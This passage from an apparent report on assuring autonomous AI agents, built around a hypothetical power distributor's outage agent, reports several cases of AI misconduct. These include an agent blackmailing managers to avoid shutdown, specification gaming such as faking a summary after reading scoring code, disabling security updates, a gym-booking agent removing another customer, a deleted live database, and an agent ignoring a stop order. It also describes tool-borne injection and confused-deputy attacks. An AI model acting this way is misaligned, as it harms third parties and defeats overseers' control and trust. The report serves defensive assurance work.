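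1. A small flaw in the software that coordinates the agents makes them replan repeatedly and pass each other vague subtasks.
2. The extra messages and tool calls strain the system, and parts of it begin to fail.
3. Agents fill the gaps with invented results. The agents that receive these results accept them as true.
4. One agent picks an outside tool that is malicious or badly configured. The tool sends back harmful instructions, which enter the system.
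5. The instructions compromise a second agent. Because the agents trust one another's messages, false information spreads further and sensitive data is exposed.

By the end, the system is unreliable, its information is wrong and its secrets are no longer safe. No single bug explains all of this, and someone who tested each of the three agents separately might have passed them all.

The scenario is hypothetical, but laboratory studies support parts of it. Wang and colleagues cite 29,000 runs in which researchers planted faults in the messages between agents. About 21% of the failures gave no immediate sign. Only about 3% of tasks still succeeded when the agents worked in a chain or a hierarchy, compared with 53% when they worked as equals, because the correct information could then travel by another route.

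The distributor's system is much simpler. Its one helper agent has read-only access and neither agent can add a supplier, which would block much of steps 4 and 5. Step 3 could still happen. If the helper reports 40 insulators in stock when there are two, the main agent won't order more, and a permission check cannot detect that the count is false.

An agent that passed its tests on a quiet network may behave differently when half of its requests time out, as they might in a storm. The model, tools and data can also change after the tests, so Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026) argue in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* that occasional document-based audits cannot keep pace with agents.

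### Three objections

**People often accept an assistant's advice without checking it.** A dispatcher who accepts every suggestion at 3 a.m. gives little protection, and Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which people overseeing a coding agent felt confident but missed hidden defects. If the dispatcher in the earlier example caught only two of the 20 bad plans, 18 would get through, compared with 20 if there were no dispatcher.

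The distributor cannot count the dispatcher as a safeguard unless it has evidence that dispatchers reject bad advice. Where they don't, it should assess the assistant almost as strictly as an agent, but their failure doesn't justify demanding less of agents. Even an inattentive dispatcher limits the damage somewhat, because a person can open only so many work orders in an hour.

Controllers and trading programs have long acted without human approval. The breaker that cut off the 1,400 homes opened automatically, and nobody would want it to wait for someone to approve. So the lack of human approval does not by itself make software unacceptable.

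But engineers demanded a great deal of evidence before giving controllers this freedom. Rabanser and colleagues note that the FAA requires flight-critical software to execute deterministically, so that the same input always gives the same result, and aims for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The US nuclear regulator sets mandatory response times for digital computers in reactors. Engineers can also describe in advance what a breaker's controller will do for any current it measures, but nobody can yet do this for a language model that reads free text and writes its own plan.

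Trading programs are a closer comparison because some of them also learn from data, but they can take far fewer kinds of action. A program that can only buy, sell or cancel is easier to limit than one that can combine a dozen tools in any order. An agent with equally few possible actions would also be easier to assure.

**A narrow agent is often safer than a widely trusted assistant.** The distributor's helper agent can only read stock and prices. An assistant that every control room in the country consults about switching could do far more harm with one persuasive mistake. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a less capable system can be highly reliable within its limits, and found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

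Violation rates also vary greatly by type of task. Dhodapkar and Pishori recorded violations in 3% of debugging runs and 4% of system administration runs, but in all runs involving research and communication. Their rules mainly track sensitive data, so the low figures do not show that an agent can safely run a server.

An agent therefore needs more assurance than an assistant that does the same job with the same consequences. When the jobs differ, however, the possible harm may matter more than whether the tool is an agent.

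### What the distributor would have to show

The table compares the evidence for an assistant and an agent that both handle outages.

| Subject | Assistant | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | The advice is accurate enough for a trained dispatcher to use | The plan is accurate enough to carry out when nobody reads it first |
| Human check | Dispatchers have the time and information to reject bad advice, and do reject it | The same for switching requests; for dispatches and small orders, other safeguards catch errors |
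| Actions | The tool changes nothing | The agent sends the right crew and orders the right part, once |
| Permissions | The tool can read only what it needs | The agent can read and change only what it needs, and the limits hold even when the model's output is wrong |
| Sequences | Dispatchers keep track of how their decisions add up | Whole simulated storms end well, including those in which each step looks acceptable |
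| Repair | Dispatchers can ignore a bad answer or ask again | The agent finds planted errors, fixes them without duplicating actions, and stops if it cannot tell whether an action went through |
| Running conditions | The data is current, and staff can work without the tool | The model, data, tools and network load match those in the tests, and the agent fails safely when they don't |

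## What it means for an agent to behave as intended

Before the distributor can show that its agent sends the right crew, it has to settle who decides which crew is right. The dispatcher wants the power back quickly, the distributor has safety rules, the vendor built the product to rank plans in a certain way, and the regulator has its own requirements. These intentions usually agree, but they may conflict during a storm.

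### Whose intention counts

Suppose the control room has rerouted power to most of the 1,400 homes, but 200 homes on the damaged stretch are still dark. The dispatcher tells the agent to get them back as fast as it can. A branch that touches a line often falls clear by itself, so switching the stretch back on might restore supply within minutes. But the line might also be lying across a road. Four intentions bear on what the agent should do:

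- The dispatcher's request is to restore power quickly.
- The distributor's policy is that a crew must check a damaged line before anyone puts power back on it.
- The vendor's design ranks plans by how many homes they reconnect per hour.
- The regulator's rule is that the distributor must protect the public from live fallen lines.

*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby et al., 2026) proposes an order of precedence for such conflicts. The organisation's intent, including its policies and compliance duties, comes first. The role's intent, meaning the responsibilities and limits of the agent's job, comes second. The developer's intent, which covers the instructions, tools and workflows built into the product, comes last. A lower source can fill gaps that a higher one leaves, but it cannot permit what the higher one forbids. The user's request is not ranked. The agent checks it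 against the other three, because a user may be mistaken or malicious.

Under this order, the agent sends a crew to check the line and tells the dispatcher why the 200 homes must wait. It drafts the switching request only after the crew reports that the line is clear. The dispatcher's request still affects which fault gets the next crew, and the vendor's ranking still helps the agent choose among the plans the policy allows.

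The scheme treats the regulator's rule as part of the organisation's policy, which works only if the distributor has understood the law. If its policy left out a legal duty, the agent could follow the policy and still break the law. The distributor should therefore rank the regulator's rule above its own policy.

People outside the company also have a stake. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) cites an account by Gabriel and Keeling in which alignment involves four parties: the AI system, the user, the developer and society. Someone walking home under the damaged line has a strong interest in the line check but cannot instruct the agent, so only the law and the distributor's policy protect that person.

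A permission check cannot settle these questions because, as Copty and colleagues point out, a permitted action can still violate intent. The outage-response agent is allowed to send any crew on shift, so the check would let it send a crew to a manager's street before the hospital. An agent that refuses an improper request has behaved as intended, so the request alone does not count as a failure.

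### Reliable, safe, secure, compliant and aligned

People use these five words almost interchangeably when they praise an agent, but an agent can have one of the properties and lack another.

| Property | Meaning | Behaviour that has it | What that behaviour lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Gives the expected result consistently | The agent always sends the nearest qualified crew, even one that has worked 16 hours | Safety |
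| Safe | Does not cause physical harm | The agent passes every storm fault to a dispatcher | Reliability |
| Secure | Outsiders cannot steer it or reach its data | No attacker can reach the agent, but it leaves out outage times that the regulator requires | Compliance |
| Compliant | Meets the rules that apply | The agent meets a target of reconnecting 90% of homes within a day by always leaving remote farms until last | Alignment |
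| Aligned | Pursues what the people responsible for it want, within limits they may not have stated | The agent waits for the line check, then accepts a forged crew report | Security |

The distributor wants all five, so an agent that lacks any of them is not behaving as intended. Alignment is the hardest to check because it depends partly on what nobody wrote down. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) discusses an agent that learned from company emails that managers planned to shut it down, and turned to blackmail to keep pursuing its objective. The agent understood its goal and could pursue it, but it did not respect limits on how to do so.

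### Uptime without security updates

ASD's ACSC and its partners give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime. The agent disables security updates because they require reboots. Uptime improves, but the operator also wanted the system to be protected. The agent has broken the operator's security policy and probably gone against the intention of whoever set the goal.

This is specification gaming, which *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) defines as an action that scores highly on an evaluation but that the model's developers or users did not intend. At the distributor, an agent judged on average repair time might open a new work order whenever a repair ran long, so that every order looked quick.

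A better specification would probably have helped in the uptime case. If planned reboots had not counted as downtime, the agent would have had little reason to avoid them. A ban on changing update settings would have ruled out this shortcut, though the agent might still have found another, such as postponing each update indefinitely.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested models in eight settings that offered such shortcuts. In one, a model had to complete a set of tasks that included summarising an article, but the article file was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older Anthropic model, read the scoring code, saw that it checked only the format, and invented a summary. Every frontier model in the study gamed its specification in most of the settings. Explicitly telling models not to exploit a particular weakness reduced the behaviour substantially but did not end it. Most of the models date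 from 2025, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

### The gym booking

In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported on a man it called Andrew, who had asked his AI assistant to book his morning gym classes. The assistant was an agent running on software called OpenClaw.

1. The agent found a way around the gym's booking limit and reserved classes months ahead.
2. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and raised the idea of moving up.
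3. The agent discovered that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It removed the customer in first place, which moved Andrew up to third.
4. Andrew asked the agent to reverse this, and it replied that it could not.

The story should be treated with some caution. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* reports considerable public scepticism because Andrew works for a company that sells AI products. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a notice about the incident the next day, but the notice relies on ABC's report, so it is not independent confirmation.

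If the account is right, the agent broke the gym's rules and wronged the other customer, but it is less clear how far it departed from Andrew's request. Niusha Shafiabady, an IT professor, told Information Age that this was a "textbook alignment failure" in which Andrew had asked for a booking and the agent escalated to removing someone. That description omits his second request, which was about moving up the list. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that Andrew asked the agent to move him up, whereas Information Age reports that he asked whether it could. If Information Age is right, the agent treated a question as an instruction. In either case, the agent did what he had asked about, but used a method he did not want.

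Andrew could have given the agent one standing limit for every task, such as "change only my own bookings, and only in ways the gym allows". That would have covered both of the agent's actions without anyone foreseeing the flaw. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* argues that Andrew could hardly have done better, because a request to book a class "without hacking anything or kicking anyone off of a waiting list" would be absurdly specific. This is a fair objection to listing every possible misdeed, but a standing limit doesn't require such a list. It is less certain that the agent would have obeyed the limit, and a simple check in the gym's own software would have protected the other customer better.

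### The firewall logs

In another hypothetical case from ASD's ACSC and its partners, an organisation gives an agent broad write access so that it can install software patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch to every device and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, although the insider is not among the IT staff authorised to request this. The deleted logs might have shown what the insider had been doing.

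The agent did exactly what the user asked, so it has not gamed anything, but it violated the operator's intention about who may give such instructions and what the agent is for. A written rule limiting the agent to installing patches would have made the second request clearly improper. The rule should not depend on the agent detecting bad motives, since an honest administrator short of disk space might use the same words.

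The operator's more serious mistake was to give a patching agent permission to delete logs. The agencies recommend running agents without write access to logs, and with that restriction the agent could not have deleted them, however it interpreted the request.

### What clearer instructions can fix

Vague instructions cause trouble even when nobody is malicious and there is no score to game. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 69 kinds of software operations task, such as deleting old branches of code or rolling back a release. They worded each task in 32 ways, varying how clearly they stated the action, the target and the possible damage.

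In the runs where an agent acted, it acted on the wrong target or went further than necessary 56% to 68% of the time, depending on the agent. This was 27% to 46% of all runs. When the instruction named the exact target, the agents did the right thing and nothing more in 68% of the runs where they acted, compared with 9% when the target was described most vaguely. The possible damage made almost no difference to whether the agents acted, and they overstepped most often on shared systems, such as those that route traffic, where one change affects many users.

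These results don't predict accident rates, because the researchers deliberately made most of the instructions vague, switched off human confirmation and used mainly smaller models. But the comparison between clear and vague targets is useful to the distributor. "Isolate the fault by the river" might fit two lines, whereas a line number and two switch numbers specify exactly which equipment is meant.

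*AM-Bench* (2026) likewise found that agents complied less well when their constraints were unclear and seldom asked for clarification. It recommends stating which data an agent may use, which operations it may perform, which changes need approval, and whether the user wants a diagnosis, a proposed change or a change made by the agent. The problem at the gym may have been confusion over which of these last three the user wanted.

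Writing intentions down also helps other software to check an agent. Copty and colleagues gave a detector a structured profile of each agent's purpose and limits, and tested how well it recognised innocent requests that fell outside the agent's job. The profile raised the detector's score from 8% to 76% on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. That test favoured the profile, because a language model had written the examples to fit the researchers' own categories. The gain was smaller on more than 10,000 recorded runs from an existing benchmark. There, the detector's score for separating good runs from bad ones rose from 0.90 to 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

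Agents may not follow even clear instructions. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Holds the Pen?*, found that agents built on seven models satisfied 80% to 86% of the directions in their specifications. The agents also reported finishing 29 to 38 percentage points more often than they passed the official checks. The distributor therefore cannot use an agent's own report as proof that the agent followed the rules.

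### The operating envelope

An operating envelope brings these limits together in one specification. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, define it as five parts:

E = ⟨Π, Σ, Φ, Γ, Λ⟩

Π is the set of actions the agent may take, and Σ is the set of subject areas it may work in. Φ contains safety properties that must hold throughout every run. Γ contains governance rules that restrict the agent's decisions. Λ is the agent's level of autonomy, from L0 to L3. At L0 the agent only suggests actions, and at L1 it proposes a whole plan for a person to approve. At L2 it acts within limits and refers uncertain cases to a person. At L3 it acts alone within the envelope and reports afterwards.

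Tuan and Sanyal's own examples come from finance. For the outage-response agent, an envelope might look like this:

| Part | Limits for the outage-response agent |
|---|---|
| Π, actions | Those the permissions table lets it take alone, including drafting switching requests |
| Σ, subject areas | Faults on the distributor's own lines and substations, and the crews and parts to repair them |
| Φ, safety properties | Alarm data is less than two minutes old; no more than ten faults are open at once |
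| Γ, governance rules | No request to put power on a damaged stretch until a crew reports it clear; no crew beyond 12 hours' work; no dispatch that leaves the hospital without a qualified crew within an hour |
| Λ, autonomy | L2 for crews, work orders and small parts orders; L0 for switching |

In this example, the limit is ten faults because the distributor's simulated storms never had more. An envelope describes the conditions in which the agent has been tested as well as what it may do.

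A run complies with the envelope only if every step passes four tests. If *s* is the situation at that step and *a* is the action, then:

1. *a* is in Π.
2. The subject areas involved in *s* are all in Σ.
3. *s* satisfies every property in Φ.
4. *s* and *a* together satisfy every rule in Γ.

Suppose the agent responds to the dispatcher by drafting a request to switch the damaged stretch back on. Drafting is a permitted action, the line belongs to the distributor, the data is fresh and only six faults are open. The draft passes the first three tests but fails the fourth, because no crew has reported the line clear.

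Where the distributor puts each limit affects when a problem is caught. The third test covers only the present situation, so a hospital rule placed in Φ would reveal the problem only after the last nearby crew had left. Placed in Γ, the same rule can take the planned dispatch into account and stop it. The tests also leave out Λ, so the requirement that people approve switching needs its own rule or permission. Tuan and Sanyal give each agent a single autonomy level, but this agent needs different levels for different tasks.

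An agent can also give wrong answers without taking a forbidden action. Tuan and Sanyal ran an agent at a Vietnamese bank to screen new customers for money laundering, in shadow mode, so its decisions did not take effect. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a rule for converting Vietnamese names dropped their accents. Test scenarios revealed that error, but a list of permitted actions would not have.

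### Can anyone specify an open-ended task?

The agent's goal, to restore supply as quickly as is safe, leaves many questions open, such as whether a dairy farm that cannot milk its cows should come before a street of holiday homes. An experienced dispatcher could decide, but might struggle to write a rule that also settled the next case. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that the reasons behind a delegated task are not a finite list of rules or a closed set of forbidden states. If so, any envelope will omit something the distributor cares about.

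One reply is that people can specify limits on actions even where they cannot specify the goal. The distributor does not need to know the best order of repairs to know that nobody should put power on an unchecked line. Such a limit also applies to shortcuts that nobody has thought of yet.

This reply works best when the harm requires a particular action, such as closing a switch. It helps less with the remote farms, because each decision that leaves them until last may be permissible. Limits also need interpretation. For example, it may be unclear whether a crew has checked a line if it drives past in the dark and sees nothing. A strict limit can also cause harm, as when the hospital rule holds back the last crew while a live wire lies outside a school, so a person must be able to make an exception.

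*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* recommends documenting the conditions for delegating a task and revising them when records of the agent's behaviour show that they are too coarse, too permissive or too brittle. For example, if the same farms waited longest in three successive storms, the distributor could add a maximum wait. The distributor could claim that its agent stays within the current limits, which is easier to support than a claim that it always does what everyone would want.

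## What an agent is permitted to do, and on whose authority

The limits in an operating envelope work only if the software that receives the agent's requests can refuse them. That software needs a reliable way to tell which agent sent a request and what that agent may do. Security engineers distinguish four things here:

- Identity is the name and record that stand for an agent in a system, such as "outage-agent-01".
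- Authentication is the check that a request really comes from the holder of that identity, usually by means of a secret key.
- Authorisation is the decision about what that identity may do, such as dispatching a crew but not editing its qualifications.
- Delegation is the passing of authority from one party to another. At the distributor, a manager lets the agent order parts, and the agent lets its helper read the price list.

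An agent can pass an identity check and still lack the authority to make a request. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) makes this a design principle for industrial systems, stating that a legitimate identity does not authorise every use of an asset.

### An instruction is not a permission

The distributor could write "never order more than $5,000 of parts" in the agent's prompt, or set the purchasing system to reject larger orders. Only the purchasing system's limit is access control, because the model may not follow its prompt. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that agents may bypass system-level instructions to achieve their objectives.

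The Replit case cited by Rabanser and colleagues shows the difference. A coding agent deleted a live database despite instructions not to. According to Okta, which sells identity software, the agent erased 1,206 executive records within seconds on 18 July 2025. *Identity and Authorization* (Kolhe, 2026) gives the same number but calls them customer records. Neither account is first-hand.

The agent's access allowed it to delete live data, whatever its instructions said. If the agent had had read-only access, the database would have rejected the command whether or not the model followed its prompt. Instructions are still worth writing because they can address choices that permissions cannot cover, but the distributor cannot offer them as evidence that an action is impossible.

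### Shared logins, old keys and stale permissions

The easiest way to give an agent access is to lend it a person's login. NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* describes this as common among both individuals and businesses. If the outage-response agent sent the wrong crew while using a dispatcher's login, the log would show the dispatcher's name, and nobody could tell from the log which of them had sent the crew. The agent could also reach everything else the dispatcher can, such as email.

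Developers often give agents a static API key instead, a long password that one program presents to another. NIST points out that such a key does not prove who is using it, and that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. Access can also remain active after it is needed. In the breach of Drift, Salesloft's sales chat product, access tokens had lasted months beyond the workflows they were for. Kolhe says the breach compromised more than 700 organisations.

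If software checks an agent's permissions only at start-up, withdrawing one later may not stop the agent from using it. Suppose the agent loads its permissions at 6 p.m., and at 9 p.m. the duty manager notices an odd order and withdraws the agent's right to buy parts. If the purchasing system still relies on the 6 p.m. permissions, the agent can go on ordering all night.

Attackers can exploit the same gap. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe an agent that sorts customer support tickets and uses a third-party scheduling component that has had broad access since start-up. When an attacker takes over the component, the agent keeps relying on its stored authorisations, so it can call account functions that should require a new check each time. Because the agent is poorly isolated from the other agents, the attacker then reaches those that handle billing and refunds.

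### The procurement scenario

The same guidance includes a hypothetical case in which nobody steals a password and the logs look normal.

1. An organisation deploys an agent to approve purchases and correspond with suppliers. To avoid friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at deployment.
2. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs without checking them.
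3. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses, and through it gains the use of the agent's access.
4. With carefully worded requests, the attacker gets the agent to change contracts and approve payments, which an ordinary user could not do. No alarm sounds.
5. The logs record every action under the agent's trusted identity, so they look legitimate and delay detection.

Security engineers call this a confused deputy, meaning a program with authority that acts for someone without it. The logs correctly record that the agent approved the payments, but not who got it to approve them. The agent already had its own identity, which did not prevent the fraud.

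An attacker could misuse the outage-response agent in the same way, perhaps through a weather service that it consults. The attacker could make it order $5,000 of parts from an approved supplier, but could not add their own supplier to receive the money. The distributor's permissions table does not stop the agent from repeating the order.

### The remedies, step by step

ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend a set of controls that depend on one another. On a storm night at the distributor, they might work like this:

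1. **Each agent has a distinct identity.** The agent and its parts helper hold separate cryptographic keys, and the distributor lists both in a registry. Its systems refuse any agent or key that is not on the list.
2. **Credentials are short-lived.** When an alarm starts a task, the agent receives a credential that covers only that task and expires when it ends. A thief who copies it has minutes to use it, not months.
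3. **Software checks every action.** Before each dispatch or order, the receiving system consults a central policy service. If the duty manager withdraws the right to buy parts at 9 p.m., an order at 9.01 fails.
4. **Delegated authority expires.** The helper may read stock and prices for ten minutes. The distributor's software records who granted this access, to whom and until when.
5. **Agents cannot change their own permissions.** A request to raise the $5,000 limit fails however good the model's reasons sound. Only a person with that responsibility can raise it.

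In the procurement scenario, short-lived credentials would have done little, because the attacker worked through the running agent, which would have kept receiving new ones. Checks on every action would have stopped the payments only if the policy was narrow enough to reject them. The organisation's main mistake was to give one agent power over contracts, payments and email. The agencies also recommend separating duties, for example by having one agent prepare a payment and another release it, so the attacker would have had to mislead both.

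### Standards for agent identity

NIST argues that operators can build much of this on existing standards. OAuth 2.0 lets a person give an application limited access without sharing a password, and SPIFFE issues identities to running programs. Newer specifications would let an agent request a narrower permission, or would carry limits along a delegation chain so that authority shrinks at each step.

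*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) is more sceptical, noting that engineers designed these standards for people, machines and ordinary applications, whereas an agent delegates work on its own and its behaviour depends on its current model and prompt. If the developer updates the model, the outage-response agent keeps the same key but may make different choices. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that agents prove cryptographically that they are running the expected, unmodified code. Such a proof would reveal a changed program, but not whether the program makes good decisions.

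Outsiders also learn little from credentials about the limits of an agent's authority. A parts supplier can confirm that an order came from the distributor's agent without knowing about the $5,000 limit. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the scope of that authority and who bears the loss from an unauthorised act are still left to contract.

Many systems do not use even the existing standards properly. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) cites a survey of 7,973 live servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to give agents access to tools. About 41% required no authentication. The surveyors also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in each. The servers surveyed were reachable over the internet, so the figures may not describe an operator's internal tools, but an agent that can choose its own tools might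 well connect to one of these servers.

NIST is still developing its advice. In February it published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), which asked the public basic questions, such as how agents differ from other software and what information is essential to identify an agent. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that NIST received more than 600 formal responses.

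The August post draws on those comments and recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, all tied to the person or system that operates it. NIST published the second post in the series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), on 27 October. It had promised that this post would cover principles "necessary for durable agentic design". Both posts are advice, and NIST plans fuller publications.

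The October tenets are separate from the seven tenets of NIST's 2020 zero-trust architecture. Zero trust means checking every request, even one from inside the company's own network. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that the 2020 tenets assume that a user or device is requesting access, and that access means reading or writing. It argues that when an agent makes the request, the operator should also monitor the agent's configuration, its model version and the integrity of its memory.

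### An access-control system in production

*Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the few systems with published results. The system controls agents that help run the network of "a major cloud provider", presumably Microsoft, where all the authors work. The network spans hundreds of data centres, and a single badly configured device can cause a regional outage.

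Each agent request carries a compound identity with three parts: a token from the person who delegated the work, the agent's own identity, and the context, such as the incident that started the task. The agent may do only what all three allow:

permitted actions = person's permissions ∩ agent's permissions ∩ what the context allows

Suppose the distributor's duty manager is allowed to order up to $50,000 of parts and the agent up to $5,000. When the agent works for the manager, its limit is still $5,000. When it works for a trainee who is not allowed to buy anything, it cannot buy anything. This rule blocks the simplest kind of confused deputy attack, such as when an insider without the right to delete firewall logs tries to get a patching agent to delete them.

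Compound identity also differs from a shared login, because the log names both the person and the agent.

A request must then pass five layers of permission, any of which can refuse it.

| Layer | Example from the cloud network | Equivalent at the distributor |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | The requester must belong to a security group | The agent must be in the registry |
| Tool | The agent may use the network map but not the device connection | The agent may use the crew roster but not payroll |
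| Function | It may look up a device but not change its configuration | It may dispatch a crew but not edit its qualifications |
| Parameter | It may not name a production environment | It may not enter an order value above $5,000 |
| Context | It may act only during an incident, on at most ten devices | It may act only while a fault is open |

Each team writes the rules for the tools it owns. After this arrangement replaced central control in the fourth month, the median time to change a policy fell from 5.3 days to 0.8.

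Riskier actions need more approval. Standing permissions cover reading and diagnosis. Configuration changes need elevated access that lasts at most eight hours, and an agent must hand them to a playbook, a fixed workflow that engineers have written, reviewed and tested. Several people must approve each write to a production system, and an agent cannot start that approval process.

Over eight months, the system governed more than 20 agents and 60 playbooks, and Malik and colleagues report no unauthorised writes. It detected 47 attempts to gain extra privileges and blocked them all. Agents regularly tried to use tools outside their scope, often because the model had hallucinated capabilities. Most refusals came at the parameter layer, so rules that covered only whole tools or functions would have let many of those requests through.

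The checks took 3.2 milliseconds on average. Okta claims that agents perform 5,000 operations a minute, and at that rate the checks would add only 16 seconds of work per minute. The agents in this deployment performed about 450 operations a day in total.

The absence of unauthorised writes mainly shows that the system's block on direct agent writes to devices and core platform services worked. If an agent recommended the wrong playbook and the playbook ran as designed, the resulting write would count as authorised. The system's developers also ran the evaluation themselves, and they could count only the attempts they detected.

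Malik and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The delegating person must have an active session, which is the most awkward limit for the distributor. An alarm at 3 a.m. starts the outage-response agent without anyone asking it to, so the distributor would have to tie the agent to whoever is on shift, or give it standing authority and lose part of the protection. The parameter rules match text patterns, which cannot capture every restriction on meaning. The system also does not fully deal with one agent relying on another's output, such as a false stock count from the parts helper.

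### Rules on sequences of actions

All five layers check each request separately. If an attacker or a mistake leads the outage-response agent to place three $4,800 orders for the same fault, each order passes because it is below $5,000 and goes to an approved supplier. The distributor then spends $14,400.

To catch this, a rule has to consider what the agent has already done. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents: Policies on Paths* takes this approach. As Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, summarises it, the central inputs to a policy are the partial execution path and the proposed next action. If *a*ₜ is the next action and *a*₁ to *a*ₜ₋₁ are the earlier ones, the two kinds of rule look like this:

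- Single-action rule: allow *a*ₜ if cost(*a*ₜ) ≤ $5,000
- Path rule: allow *a*ₜ if cost(*a*₁) + … + cost(*a*ₜ) ≤ $5,000

The path rule allows the first order but refuses the second because it would bring the total to $9,600. The distributor has to choose where the path begins. A limit per fault would allow $35,000 in orders in a storm with seven faults, while a limit per night might leave the seventh fault without parts.

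The limit also has to cover every agent working on the task. Wei and Xiong point out that if two agents are each permitted one purchase, they will make two in total. Similarly, if two copies of the outage-response agent check a shared budget at the same moment, both may find $5,000 left and both may spend it. The purchasing system can prevent this by checking the balance and reserving the money in a single step, so the other copy finds the reduced balance.

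A path rule can also track where information goes. If the software labels a customer's medical details when the agent reads them, and keeps the label on any text the agent writes from them, it can refuse to send that text to a supplier. A permission to send email cannot do this because, as Wei and Xiong point out, it does not specify which emails the agent may send. They propose that operators authorise effects instead: what data the agent may read, whom it may tell, what it may change and how much it may spend.

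Wei and Xiong's model guarantees that the agent stays within those effects only if each tool's description is true. If a tool is described as looking up prices but also reserves stock, the guarantee fails. They have specified the model but have not yet measured it in operation.

Conditions can also change between the decision and the action. The policy service might approve a dispatch at 2.10 a.m., but if the connection then drops for 40 minutes, the crew may have passed its 12-hour limit by the time the request arrives. Koch recommends tying each approval to an exact scope and period, and checking authority again immediately before the action takes effect. Koch's proposal concerns software and hardware engineering, but the same reasoning applies to dispatching a crew.

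### What tight permissions cost

Restricting an agent's permissions reduces the harm it can do but may also keep it from doing useful work. If both approved suppliers run out of insulators during a storm, the outage-response agent cannot order from a third, even if one has plenty. A person has to approve the new supplier first, and the homes stay without power during the delay.

Least privilege is also hard to apply because nobody knows exactly what access an agent needs until it has chosen a plan. Wei and Xiong compare two ways of producing the same report, one using approved records locally and the other sending them to an outside analysis service. Permissions that exactly fit the second plan are still excessive, because the first produces the report without disclosing anything. The distributor could grant access for both plans and accept the extra risk, or allow only the local plan, in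 which case the agent will sometimes fail.

In Malik and colleagues' deployment, the system wrongly blocked 0.3% of legitimate operations, or one or two a day if that rate applies to all 450 daily agent operations. But this figure covers only requests that agents made. The system hides any tool that an agent may not use, so a model might never propose a repair that needs it, and no refusal would appear in the statistics. Malik and colleagues report that their agents resolved more than 1,400 operational tasks, which shows that restricted agents can be useful, but they did not compare them with agents that had wider access.

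Playbooks recover some of the lost usefulness where the work is predictable. The distributor could write one for buying emergency parts from a reserve list of suppliers, and let the agent start it but not alter it. Playbooks help less with faults that nobody foresaw, when an agent's ability to plan would be most valuable.

Having the agent ask a person whenever it needs more access is a poor substitute. NIST warns that frequent requests train people to click "allow" without thinking. ASD's ACSC and its partners suggest starting with narrow access, widening it as evidence accumulates, and narrowing it again after failures. A log of refused requests would be a good place for the distributor to start. If the agent had asked for the same blocked supplier in four storms and the duty manager had approved it each time, the distributor would have a reason to add that supplier to the list.

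## Human approval, interruption and safe fallback

Control-room staff approve the agent's switching requests, and the duty manager approves its larger orders. The distributor needs to know how many of the agent's mistakes they would catch. It must also be able to stop the agent in the middle of a task and keep operating safely without it.

### Approval, live monitoring and later review

ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend mandatory approval of decisions, live monitoring with the power to interrupt, and auditing after the task with a way to reverse the agent's actions. The right choice depends on how fast an action takes effect, whether anyone can undo it and whether it could hurt somebody.

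| Form of oversight | Suits | Fails when | Example at the distributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before the action | Dangerous or irreversible actions that can wait | The action must happen within seconds | Closing a switch |
| Live monitoring and interruption | Long tasks that go wrong gradually | The harm happens before anyone can react | Sending crews out during a storm |
| Review and reversal afterwards | Frequent, cheap actions that staff can undo | Someone outside has already acted on the mistake | Reserving stock |

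Actions that are both urgent and dangerous, such as cutting the power to a falling line, need automatic equipment.

Live monitoring needs a stop control that works. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued when she told it to stop. The distributor's stop button should therefore withdraw the agent's credentials instead of sending it another instruction.

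Refusing a request may not stop the agent either. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) turned down several requests, but the agent then tried another approach. The practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit.

### How many actions one person can check

If an agent proposes 600 actions during a 12-hour shift, a reviewer who does nothing else has 72 seconds for each. With 6,000 actions, the reviewer has about 7 seconds for each, which is barely enough to read the request.

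These averages overstate the time a reviewer would have for each request when requests peak, because faults cluster. If 200 of the 600 requests came in the worst hour of a storm, the reviewer would have 18 seconds for each.

The number of errors that get past the reviewer depends on the number of actions *N*, the share that are wrong *e*, and the share of wrong actions the reviewer catches *c*:

errors that pass = *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*)

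The table assumes that 2% of the agent's proposals are wrong. The catch rates are also invented.

| Proposed actions | Time for each | Wrong actions | Catch rate | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 72 seconds | 12 | 80% | About 2 |
| 6,000 | 7 seconds | 120 | 80% | 24 |
| 6,000 | 7 seconds | 120 | 20% | 96 |

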